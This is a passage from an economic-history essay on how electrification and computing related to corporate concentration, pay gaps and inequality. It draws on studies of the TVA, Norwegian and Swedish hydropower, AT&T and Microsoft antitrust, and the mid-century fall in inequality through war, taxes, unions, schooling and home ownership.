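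The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation founded in 1933, built dams and sold cheap power in a poor part of the South. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) estimates its effects by comparing the region with places where similar authorities were proposed but Congress never approved them. This is better than a comparison with the whole country, though Congress may have chosen the Tennessee Valley for reasons that also affected its later growth.

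Kline and Moretti find that the Tennessee Valley's early gains in farm jobs reversed after the federal subsidies ended. Manufacturing jobs kept increasing long after that, probably because factories became more productive when they had other factories nearby. Nationally, the benefits of this clustering roughly canceled out, because a factory that chose Tennessee helped its new neighbors at the expense of some other place. But the authority's dams and other infrastructure also raised national manufacturing productivity directly, by enough to cover the program's cost.

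Public ownership has lasted. Rao (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, which the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute publishes, reports that more than 2,500 publicly owned utilities and rural cooperatives serve a quarter of American power customers. The institute's legal director, Sandeep Vaheesan, says that publicly owned utilities charge less on average and restore power faster. Public ownership may not be the cause, since many of these utilities have tax advantages or access to cheap federal hydropower.

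Norway used ownership law more directly to decide who would control its electricity. In 1909, foreigners owned 47 percent of the capital in Norwegian electricity production and 85 percent in the chemical industry, which depended on cheap power. After a public outcry about the loss of the best waterfalls, a 1917 law restricted private and foreign ownership and required waterfall rights to revert to the government after 60 to 80 years. Afterward, there were fewer private projects and more public ones.

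### Did electricity strengthen workers?

Norway's geography allows a fairly good test of what electrification did for unskilled workers. Early power lines could not carry electricity far, so factories had to locate near waterfalls. Leknes and Modalsli measured each rural municipality's hydropower potential from the steepness and flow of its rivers. Before 1900, this potential was not clearly related to local industrial growth. They then matched individual men's records across the 1900 and 1910 censuses.

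Unskilled manual workers in places that gained a hydropower plant were 5 percentage points more likely than similar workers elsewhere to move into skilled manual or white-collar jobs. The estimate based on rivers is 14 points but much less precise. Sons of unskilled workers were 11 points more likely to rise above their fathers' occupations. Skilled manual workers earned about 80 percent more than unskilled ones. The main results are based on where people lived in 1900, so they do not simply reflect ambitious workers moving to the new factory towns.

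In Sweden, workers used electrification to bargain. The government built a power line between two large hydroelectric plants, and Molinder and colleagues compared the 192 parishes along it with the rest of the country. The two groups had similar numbers of strikes before the line arrived. Afterward, strikes rose by about 11 percent in the connected parishes, and the number of striking workers rose by about 42 percent. The 11 percent figure understates the change because the researchers added one to every parish's strike count before calculating percentages, since most parishes had no strikes. For a parish that would otherwise have had none, the estimated increase is about 0.12 strikes over four years, which is substantial given that the average parish had only about 0.3.

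Most of the increase came from strikes for higher wages, and few strikes were about job losses or wage cuts. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the entire Swedish record that might have been attempts to block new technology. The extra strikes occurred in industry and services, where demand for workers was growing, and were concentrated in parishes that were already industrial. Farm workers, whose jobs electric threshing machines could replace, did not strike significantly more.

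This supports the break view's claim that, in the past, workers could win concessions when employers needed them. But unions are another possible explanation. Half of Swedish metalworkers belonged to a union by about 1900, while farm laborers had no lasting national union until 1918. Labor demand and organization probably reinforced each other, and the study cannot separate their effects. Its evidence about who received the gains is also indirect, because it counts strikes, not the raises workers won.

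The studies disagree about several other effects:

| Question | Sweden | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did farm work shrink? | Yes, by 2.3 percentage points of the population | Yes, though the river-based estimate is imprecise | It grew in several studies of rural electrification, but another links electricity to 18 percent of the fall in farmers' share of employment from 1910 to 1940 |
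| Did the local labor force grow? | Yes, by about 11 percent | By 14 percent in one estimate, but not in the river-based one | Population grew in some studies but not in others |
| Which jobs gained? | Medium-skilled jobs | Skilled jobs, open to unskilled workers | Skilled factory jobs in one study, and both white-collar and unskilled jobs in another |

The disagreement about farming is the easiest to explain. American rural programs made farming more attractive by bringing power to farms, while hydropower in Norway attracted factories that drew people away from farming. The Tennessee Valley's temporary gain in farm jobs suggests that timing and subsidies also matter.

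The disagreement about skills is harder to resolve. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that technology in this period raised American manufacturers' demand for skilled workers, but Rowena Gray found that electrification reduced demand for semi-skilled factory workers and raised it for those with more or less skill. A 2018 version of the Norwegian study by Leknes and Modalsli also reported fewer jobs in the middle. Molinder and colleagues found the reverse in Sweden, and suggest that the American results differ because they cover only manufacturing. A study of the whole economy would count a farm laborer who became a machine operator as a gain, but a study of factories would miss the move and might record only the craftsman whom the operator replaced.

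## Computing: cheaper machines, larger firms and wider pay gaps

In 1984, about 8 percent of American households had a computer. By 2021, 95 percent did, counting smartphones. A student with a cheap laptop can now run calculations that only governments and large companies could have paid for in 1970. Small electric motors had helped keep workshops in business, but as computers spread, the largest companies increased their share of the American economy, and the incomes of the best-paid people rose faster than everyone else's. Computers probably contributed to both changes, but large firms' share had been growing long before anyone used a computer, and economists still disagree about how much top incomes rose.

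### A hundred years of growing firms

The longest record comes from tax returns, which the Internal Revenue Service has used since 1918 to publish statistics on corporations by size. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) estimates from these statistics that the largest one percent of corporations owned 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share owned by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period. Sales are less concentrated than assets, but the top one percent's share of sales also rose, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

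| Average share of assets held by the largest 1% of corporations in each sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |

Computers cannot have started this trend. The top one percent's share rose by 13 percentage points between the 1930s and the 1970s, when few businesses had a computer, and by 12 points over the next forty years. In manufacturing the trend goes back further. The hundred largest manufacturers held about 20 percent of the sector's assets in 1909 and more than 50 percent by the 1970s.

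Computers may still have strengthened the trend toward concentration. The top 1 percent of corporations had less room to increase their share as it approached 100 percent, so it helps to look at the share held by the other 99 percent. That share fell by about half in the first period, from 28 to 15 percent, and by four-fifths in the second, to 3 percent. Concentration in services and trade also rose mostly after the 1970s, when computers were spreading through offices and shops.

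The top one percent of US corporations grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, because the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. A million new one-person companies would add 10,000 firms to the top one percent and raise its share, even if no large firm grew. To check for this, Kwon and colleagues also measured the top one percent's share of what the top ten percent owned, and the sales of a fixed number of firms, such as the 500 largest manufacturers. Both measures show similar trends. Studies of only the twenty or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends, so these figures are better evidence about large firms in general than about a few giants.

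Kwon and colleagues draw no conclusions about market power. Profits as a percentage of sales show no long-run trend in their data. They collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and have risen slightly since. If large firms had gained power over prices throughout the century, this percentage would probably have trended upward.

### Why large firms grew

In a 2021 draft of the same study, Kwon and colleagues suggested that industries had become more concentrated because of stronger economies of scale, meaning that the cost of each unit falls as a firm produces more. The timing and degree of concentration in an industry matched rises in its investment in research and information technology, and the industries that concentrated more also increased their output faster.

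This could explain how cheap computers helped large firms. Suppose a system for tracking stock costs $10 million to develop. A chain with ten stores pays $1 million per store, while a chain with a thousand pays $10,000. Cheaper computers reduce the cost of equipping each store but do little to reduce the cost of writing the software, so the large chain keeps its advantage.

The published article leaves out this analysis and treats the cause as an open question. That seems right, since large firms may also spend more on research because they are large. Some industries became more concentrated without much help from computers, such as restaurants, where concentration began to rise in the 1960s when the big chains appeared.

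Antitrust policy does not explain the trend well either. In an article for ProMarket, the same economists report no significant relationship between concentration and either the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department filed or its antitrust division's budget. These measures are crude, since one case against a national telephone monopoly may matter more than fifty against local price-fixers. But concentration kept rising through periods of both strict and lenient enforcement.

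Some economists at New York University disagree, according to Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth*. They argue that concentration and profits rose in the United States but not in Europe, which had access to the same technology, and they partly blame weak American competition policy and corporate lobbying. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) finds that concentration also rose in Europe. In Germany, France, Switzerland and the other countries with sales data, the top one percent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent by the 2010s.

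Both could be right, because Ma and colleagues measure large firms' share of whole economies over many decades, while the New York University argument is about competition in recent decades. European firms could have grown larger while facing more rivals in each market. The growth of large firms is too widespread for American policy to be its main cause, but weak policy may still have let some American firms charge more.

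Ma and colleagues find that the top one percent of firms by number of workers employed about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century. They suggest that large firms expanded partly by automating, especially in manufacturing. In retail and wholesale trade, which had less scope for automation, the largest firms' share of jobs rose almost as much as their share of sales.

### How computers widened pay gaps

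The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, which programmers can reduce to explicit rules. A computer could add up a payroll or control a repetitive step on an assembly line, but it could not negotiate a contract or clean a hotel room. It could still make the negotiator more productive by finding information quickly. Computers raised demand for graduates and reduced it for workers in the middle of the pay scale, where many clerks and machine operators had been. AI can do many tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, so it may affect different workers.

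Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, measured how much of this replacement each group of American workers experienced, with groups defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. In simplified form, their measure is:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's wages earned in the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in routine jobs there, relative to the industry's average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labor share due to automation)

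Suppose a group earns half its wages in car plants, where automation has cut the labor share by 20 percent, and half in hospitals, where automation has not reduced it. If the group is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as other car workers, its task displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 percent. A group that also earns half its wages in car plants but mostly designs the cars might have a relative concentration in routine jobs of 0.2, and so a task displacement of 2 percent.

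Groups of workers who were displaced more by automation fared worse on pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. The relationship holds when they control for market power and the decline of unions, which is evidence that weaker unions alone don't explain the pay gaps. It is weaker evidence against the institutions view as a whole, because laws and taxes can influence which tasks firms automate.

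Automation can widen pay gaps without making the economy much more productive. If a clerk costs $40,000 a year and a machine can do the same work for $38,000, the employer saves only $2,000, but the clerk loses a $40,000 job. There may be little extra wealth to create new jobs elsewhere.

The 50 to 70 percent figure covers more than computing, since firms also automated with robots and other specialized machinery. It also concerns pay gaps between groups, so it cannot explain why chief executives' pay rose so much faster than that of other graduates their age.

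Another explanation concerns how income is divided between workers and owners. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) argues that customers have shifted toward the most productive firms in each industry, which pay a smaller share of their income in wages. Suppose two firms each earn $100 million after paying their suppliers. One pays 50 percent of that to its workers and the other pays 70 percent, so workers receive 60 percent overall. If online shopping makes prices easier to compare, and the first firm's income grows to $160 million while the second's shrinks to $40 million, workers receive 54 percent overall, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays them.

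Autor and colleagues find the pattern this theory predicts. The labor share fell most in the industries that concentrated most, and it fell mainly because sales moved between firms. Productivity also grew faster in these industries, so many superstars probably won customers by being better or cheaper, which fits the diffusion view. But the economy's average markup, the gap between price and cost, rose as sales moved to firms with high markups. Customers can benefit from such firms while owners receive a growing share of the income.

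Superstar firms explain only part of the pay gaps between workers. Jae Song and colleagues found in 2019 that about two-thirds of the rise in American earnings inequality since 1978 was between firms rather than within them. Most of the between-firm rise came from highly paid workers increasingly working at the same firms. A company that contracts out its cleaning can increase this kind of inequality even if it pays its remaining staff no more than before.

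### How far top incomes rose

Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2018 that the richest one percent of Americans received about 11 percent of national income before taxes in 1980 and about 20 percent in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimated in 2024 that the share had reached only about 14 percent by 2019. After taxes and government benefits, they found little change in the share since the 1960s, while Piketty and his colleagues found a substantial rise.

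Both teams used tax returns, but returns leave out about 40 percent of national income. Much of the dispute is about income that people illegally fail to report. Piketty and colleagues assigned most of it in proportion to the income people did report, so their estimates gave a large part of it to people already at the top. Auten and Splinter relied more on random audits, which find a lot of unreported income among people who reported modest amounts. Their critics reply that ordinary audits often miss the offshore accounts and complicated partnerships that the very rich use.

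The after-tax figures also depend on how researchers divide up public spending that isn't paid to individuals, such as spending on schools and the army. Piketty and colleagues divided it in proportion to income, while Auten and Splinter divided half of it equally among everyone. Neither choice is obviously correct. But the Congressional Budget Office, using its own methods, also finds a substantial rise in the top one percent's share of after-tax income, which is a reason to doubt that the share barely rose.

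Matthew Smith and colleagues found in 2019 that much of the income of the top one percent comes from private, medium-sized businesses whose owners work in them, such as medical practices and consulting firms. Most people at the top are not owners of technology companies, so the rise of giant companies and the rise of top incomes are partly separate.

Income inequality grew by different amounts in countries that bought the same computers. The *World Inequality Report 2018* estimated that the top one percent received about 10 percent of income in both Western Europe and the United States in 1980. By 2016, the share was about 12 percent in Western Europe and 20 percent in the United States. Technology alone cannot explain a gap that large. But the American figure follows Piketty and colleagues' methods. If Auten and Splinter are right, the gap is probably much smaller, although their methods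 might lower the European figure too.

Tax policy is a plausible cause of the difference. The United States cut its top income tax rate from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva found in 2014 that the rich countries that had cut their top rates most since the 1960s also had the largest increases in top income shares. Lower rates give executives more reason to bargain for higher pay, but they also give people less reason to hide income, so some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting rather than higher incomes. Even so, this comparison between countries is stronger evidence for the institutions view of top incomes than anything in the American data alone.

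### Opening Bell's patents

American antitrust cases are another test of what law can do, and the best evidence concerns AT&T, the telephone monopoly whose companies were known as the Bell System. In the mid-1950s, its local companies provided 85 percent of local telephone service, and it controlled nearly all long-distance lines. Its manufacturer, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment. Its research company, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, the switch on which all modern computers depend.

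In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. AT&T's lawyers had reason to avoid looking greedy, and in 1952 the company began to license its transistor patents to anyone for a $25,000 advance on royalties. It also taught licensees how to make transistors. Texas Instruments and a struggling young Japanese company, later known as Sony, were among those that took up the technology. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, find that the number of inventions building on the transistor patents then jumped, especially in other fields of technology. The number did not jump again when AT&T cut its royalty from 5 percent to 2 percent in 1953, so access and training seem to have mattered more than the price.

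The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The Defense Department had lobbied to keep the Bell System together because it depended on Bell Labs for military research, and AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The business restriction kept the world's largest private company from selling computers. It was also one reason AT&T licensed Unix, a Bell Labs operating system, cheaply to universities instead of building a software business around it.

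*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared Bell's patents with other patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Inventors continued to cite the two sets about equally through 1954. They then cited Bell's patents more often, and the decree increased those citations by 17 percent over five years. The increase was 32 percent among new firms and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. This is good evidence that the patents had been holding back newcomers, though a citation shows only that someone built on an invention, not that customers gained from it.

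The decree failed in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, where Watzinger and colleagues find almost no increase in innovation. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The patents helped newcomers in electronics and computing because Bell did not control the customers in those markets.

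### Breaking up AT&T

The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies. The seven new regional companies could buy equipment from anyone and had to connect their customers to every long-distance provider on equal terms. The share of equipment that they and AT&T bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that American inventors filed 19 percent more telecommunications patents a year than they would have without the breakup, with a plausible range of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's successors filed about 24 percent fewer patents but produced no fewer important inventions. Research spending in the industry also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were just patenting more of their existing work.

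The breakup opened the market, which free patents had not done, but it came 35 years after the first lawsuit. Watzinger and Schnitzer count it as the only American breakup of a monopolist in the past century under the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization.

### IBM and Microsoft

The cases against IBM and Microsoft are harder to judge because nobody has an equally good comparison. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, when the company supplied around 70 percent of large computers. That year IBM announced it would sell software separately instead of including it in the price of its machines, which gave independent software companies a real market. The lawsuit probably encouraged the change, but IBM's software costs were also rising, and historians disagree about which mattered more. The government dropped the case in 1982 without winning any remedy.

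Microsoft benefited from the independent software market. IBM chose Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in 1981 and let Microsoft sell the system to other manufacturers. By the late 1990s Microsoft supplied more than 90 percent of operating systems for personal computers, and in 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued it for illegally protecting that monopoly. Microsoft had pressed computer makers to favor its web browser over Netscape's, which might eventually have let people run programs without Windows.

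A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000. The next year, an appeals court agreed that the company had broken the law but reversed the breakup order. Under the settlement that followed, computer makers could promote rival software, and Microsoft had to disclose how other companies' programs could work with Windows. Windows still ran more than 90 percent of personal computers several years later, so the case did little to open that market directly.

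Some observers think the case made Microsoft too cautious to block Google while Google was small. This is possible but hard to test, because Google also had a better search engine. The competition that reduced Microsoft's power came largely from websites and smartphones that did not need Windows, much as trucks had competed with railroads without using their track. Google then became so large that the government sued it for monopolization in 2020. Opening a market can let new companies overtake the old leader without making the leading companies smaller.

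### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress tried to open several markets with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter each other's businesses, and it required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. It also loosened limits on the ownership of broadcasters and removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own.

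Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) sums up the next thirty years as "scale won". The regional companies merged, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Cable companies combined into a few national ones, and the radio company Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200. The leasing rules required local telephone companies to help their competitors. A similar conflict of interest had kept the equipment market closed after 1956. The companies fought the rules in court, and regulators had abandoned the most important ones by 2005.

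The act partly succeeded. Cable companies began to sell telephone service, telephone companies began to sell television, and many households that had one provider for each service could now choose between two. But most of this competition came from companies that already owned a network, and few newcomers that leased one survived.

Unlike local telephone networks, the internet was open to newcomers. Google and Facebook could reach customers without owning wires to their homes, because internet standards were public and network owners generally carried everyone's traffic. As the two companies grew, they built more closed systems of their own, and Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that the same could happen with AI.

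## Why inequality fell between 1910 and 1970: war, taxes, unions and schools

The growth of top incomes in the computer era partly reversed a long fall in inequality. *Wealth and History* (Waldenström, 2021) compares six Western countries, where the richest one percent owned between 50 and 70 percent of private wealth around 1910 and 20 to 30 percent by the 1970s. Their share has since stayed low in Europe but risen to almost 40 percent in the United States.

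Income became less concentrated too. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimated in 2003 that the top tenth of Americans received about 45 percent of income in the late 1920s and the 1930s, but only about a third from the mid-1940s through the 1970s. In *How Pronounced is the U-Curve?* (2022), Geloso, Magness and colleagues find that this share started lower and fell less, and they think the Great Depression contributed more to the fall than the Second World War did.

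Factories, farms and homes were getting electricity during the same decades, so a general-purpose technology can spread while wealth becomes much less concentrated. Economists and historians disagree about why inequality fell.

### War as a destroyer of fortunes

Piketty argued in his 2013 book on capital that inequality fell because two world wars and the Depression destroyed a great deal of wealth, and high taxes then kept large fortunes from growing back. The historian Walter Scheidel went further in 2017, arguing that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality substantially.

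Destruction reduces inequality only if the rich lose a larger proportion of what they own than everyone else does. If bombs destroyed a tenth of everyone's property, the top one percent's share would stay the same. But many rich Europeans held government bonds, which lost most of their value to inflation. If prices rise fivefold, a family with all its money in bonds loses four-fifths of its real wealth, while a family that owns a small farm may lose nothing.

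Europe may have had less capital to lose than Piketty thought. He and Gabriel Zucman estimated that private wealth in the large European economies was worth six to eight years of national income before 1914. Newer estimates that Waldenström reviews put it at about five years, no higher than in the United States. A change in the data source may explain much of the apparent collapse in Britain between 1913 and 1920. France and Germany are the countries most likely to have suffered lasting damage from the wars.

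### The test from neutral countries

Sweden fought in neither world war, but its top tenth's share of income fell from 48 percent in 1900 to 37 percent in 1950, according to *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation*, for which Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado (2026) collected about 232,000 individual tax returns. Income from capital shrank from 9 to 2 percent of the income on these returns between 1920 and 1950. This helped reduce inequality, but inequality would have fallen without it, because the Gini coefficient for labor income alone fell from 0.63 to 0.53.

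Bengtsson and colleagues attribute much of the fall in Sweden's inequality to the movement of workers out of farming, which employed 72 percent of workers in 1870 and 23 percent in 1950. Farming was very unequal. In 1870, more than a fifth of the labor force were hired farm workers, and about another fifth were unpaid relatives of farmers. By 1950 most of these jobs had disappeared, and industry and offices offered better ones. Most of the overall decline came from falling inequality within towns and within the countryside.

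Bengtsson and colleagues say this accounting of what changed cannot identify the underlying causes. Workers left farming in every industrial country, so that shift also can't explain why incomes in Sweden became more equal than elsewhere. They suggest some causes specific to Sweden. Emigration to America cut the population by about a quarter and gave the remaining workers more bargaining power. Unions were bargaining effectively by the 1910s. From the 1930s, Social Democratic governments merged small farms that could not pay decent wages.

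Switzerland was neutral too, but Piketty, Saez and Fabien Dell found in 2007 that its wealth and income became only slightly less concentrated over the century. Switzerland never taxed the rich very heavily. Together the two countries are good evidence that inequality could fall a long way without wartime destruction, but that economic growth alone did not guarantee it. They are not a perfect test, because the wars also disrupted trade and politics in neutral countries.

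### Conscripting wealth

Wars may have reduced inequality more by raising taxes than by destroying property. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) compares the top income tax rates of 20 countries over two centuries. After a country mobilized a mass army, its top rate was 15 to 17 percentage points higher than otherwise expected. Giving all men the vote did not raise it. In one version of the analysis, almost the entire effect of war occurred in countries with competitive elections, but in another, the difference between countries with and without such elections was small enough to be due to chance.

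They think voters accepted high taxes on the rich as compensation for conscription, since the state was already demanding young men's lives. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July. Estimates of the total tax burden in Britain show how much more the wars cost the rich:

| Yearly income | Tax in 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
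|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

Governments' need for money is unlikely to be the only reason they adopted progressive taxes. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev 2025) compares places within England and Wales, which all shared the same national debt, by matching the home addresses of about 840,000 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and this link was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that the debt probably mattered too.

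In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, the law professor Daniel Hemel suggests that bargaining power mattered more than fairness. Armies needed enormous numbers of men, and the rich could not supply them. Scheve and Stasavage note that railroads made such armies possible and that long-range weapons later made them less useful. If Hemel is right, the history of taxation supports the break view's claim that the rich made concessions while they needed everyone else.

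Neither version explains why the taxes lasted. The top American rate stayed above 90 percent for a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. The Second World War also fits the theory less well than the First. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté's *Income Taxes and Redistribution in the Early Twentieth Century* finds that income taxes in Britain, Sweden and the United States raised more money in the Second World War but became less progressive. The number of Americans who paid income tax grew about tenfold during that war, so the tax no longer fell mainly on the rich.

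High taxes probably reduced wealth inequality, mostly by slowing the growth of large fortunes. Suppose a family has $100 million, earns 5 percent a year and reinvests all of it. After thirty years it has $432 million. With an 80 percent tax on those earnings, it has $135 million. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, the untaxed fortune grows by 78 percent relative to national income, and the taxed one shrinks by 44 percent. Scheve and Stasavage find that high tax rates tended to precede falls in inequality, while high inequality did not tend to precede tax increases. This is a reason to doubt that democracies automatically correct extreme inequality. Taxes cannot explain most of the early fall in inequality in Sweden, though, because the country developed its progressive tax system mainly from the 1940s.

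### What unions contributed

American surveys did not consistently record both pay and union membership until the 1970s, when unions were already in decline. So Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, used old opinion polls, mostly from Gallup, in which about 980,000 people reported whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. Between 11 and 15 percent of households had a union member in the late 1930s, and the share roughly doubled during the Second World War.

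Union households earned 10 to 20 percent more than similar households without a member, and the advantage was larger for people with less schooling. In the middle of the century union members were also less educated than other workers, so unions were raising the pay of people who would otherwise have earned little. To measure the effect on the whole country, Farber and colleagues estimated what incomes would have looked like if union households had earned the same as similar non-union ones:

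effect of unions = (actual Gini − Gini without unions) in 1968 − (actual Gini − Gini without unions) in 1936

By this method, unions account for about a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient between 1936 and 1968. The method does not count any effect on nonunion workers, whose employers might have raised pay to keep unions out. Comparing states over time puts the share due to unions at 14 to 17 percent. Using national trends puts it at 35 percent, which the economists regard as an upper bound.

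Unions might have grown in places where inequality was already falling for some other reason. Researchers checked this using two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organize, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at companies with defense contracts. In states where these policies had more effect, union membership grew more and inequality fell further. The estimates imply that a 10-percentage-point increase in union membership cut the top tenth's share of income by about 6 percentage points.

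During the Korean War, defense contracts went largely to the same states, but this time the government did not require contractors to accept unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in those states than elsewhere, which makes it less likely that the factory work itself had reduced inequality in the 1940s. The 6-point estimate is still uncertain because it relies on two unusual episodes and fewer than fifty states, and the evidence from the Wagner Act alone is too weak to rule out zero effect. Farber and colleagues advise extreme caution about applying the estimate to other periods.

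This is among the best evidence for the institutions view, because the law changed before incomes did. But it leaves most of the fall in American income inequality unexplained.

### The race between schooling and technology

In 2008, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz described the American wage structure as the result of a race between technology and education. New technology raises demand for educated workers, which increases their pay advantage, and schools raise the supply, which reduces it. They estimate that if the number of college graduates per high-school graduate rises by 10 percent and demand doesn't change, college graduates' pay advantage falls by about 6 percent.

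For much of the period, the supply of educated workers grew faster than demand for them. About 9 percent of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940. As high schools trained more clerks and bookkeepers, who had once been scarce, their pay advantage over manual workers shrank.

Technology may have made it easier for schooling to keep up with the demand for skills. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues that electricity and the assembly line raised demand for semi-skilled workers, and that their wages then grew quickly. He reports that average yearly pay in the American car industry doubled from about $800 in 1914 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Prices rose by about 70 percent over that decade, though, so the real gain was less than a fifth. Studies of electrification also disagree about which workers benefited, so this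 explanation is less certain than the one about schools.

Schooling is a poor explanation for the fall in inequality in the 1940s. Goldin and Katz themselves thought that pay gaps had narrowed by much more than supply and demand could account for, and that unions were partly responsible. Schooling explains the fall in Sweden even less well. In 1930 only about 1 percent of Swedish workers had a university degree and about 2 percent had finished upper secondary school, and these schools expanded mainly after 1950, when much of the fall had already happened. Schooling also explains little about the very rich, whose position depended more on property than on education.

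### Homes and pensions

Most of these explanations are about losses among the rich. Waldenström (2024), in the published version of *Wealth and History*, argues that wealth inequality fell mainly because everyone else acquired wealth. Suppose the richest one percent own $60 billion and everyone else owns $40 billion. If the rich keep what they have while everyone else's wealth grows to $240 billion, the top one percent's share falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

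Around 1900, large farms and businesses made up most private wealth. Housing and pension funds grew from about a quarter of it in 1950 to about three-quarters today, and many more people own them. The same shift happened in countries that avoided the wars, so Waldenström thinks wars and taxes were secondary causes of the fall in inequality.

The timing fits less well for the earlier decades. The top one percent's share began to fall in the 1920s, but home ownership spread widely only after 1950. Until then the top tenth's share was fairly stable, so the first people to catch up were mostly those in the top tenth but below the top one percent. Pension funds grew fastest after the 1970s, when the fall was already over. Ordinary people also needed to be able to save before they could buy homes, and Waldenström credits that ability to wider voting rights, better schools and stronger labor rights.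 His explanation therefore depends partly on the institutions that the other accounts emphasize.

Public pensions spread security further. Counting the value of future state pensions and similar benefits as wealth would lower the top one percent's share in the United States from about 35 to 20 percent. But nobody can sell a public pension to start a company or use it to outvote other shareholders, so the adjusted share is a better measure of living standards than of power.

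### Which policies changed who owned and earned

Several of these causes reinforced one another, and no estimate divides the whole fall in inequality among them. The evidence is strongest for unions and schooling narrowing pay gaps, and for home ownership spreading wealth. Taxes probably mattered more for the largest fortunes than for ordinary pay.

War, taxes, unions and schools all changed who earned or owned something, whereas railroad rate regulation mostly changed prices. It could protect a farmer from an unfair charge, but the same people still owned the railroad. The 1935 utility act went further by breaking up chains of holding companies, though it did little for most households' wealth. Capping the price of AI services would likewise help customers without giving them shares in the companies, and it would do nothing for workers who lost their jobs to AI.

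Only some of the policies that changed ownership and earnings needed a catastrophe. High taxes on the rich mostly came with war. The Wagner Act passed during the Depression, after a wave of strikes, and the Supreme Court upheld it by a single vote. But American towns built high schools in peacetime and paid for them with local taxes, largely because many parents expected their own children to attend. Programs that benefit most voters seem easier to pass than ones that take from a powerful minority.

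*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020), a study of up to 18 countries, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

### How long effective laws took

The delays below run from roughly when a technology came into wide use to the first law that governments could effectively enforce against a major abuse. Both dates involve judgment. British cotton mills, for example, had employed children for about fifty years before steam caught up with water power.

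| Technology and problem | Wide use | First effective law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-powered factories in Britain: child labor | About 1830 | Factory Act with inspectors, 1833 | 3 years |
| American railroads: unfair rates | About 1860 | Hepburn Act, 1906 | 46 years |
| American electricity: holding companies | About 1920 | Public Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | 15 years |
| Internet platforms in the European Union: control of rivals' access to customers | About 2006 | Digital Markets Act, main duties from 2024 | 18 years, if it proves effective |
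| Generative AI: concentration of wealth and power | About 2025 | None yet | Unknown |

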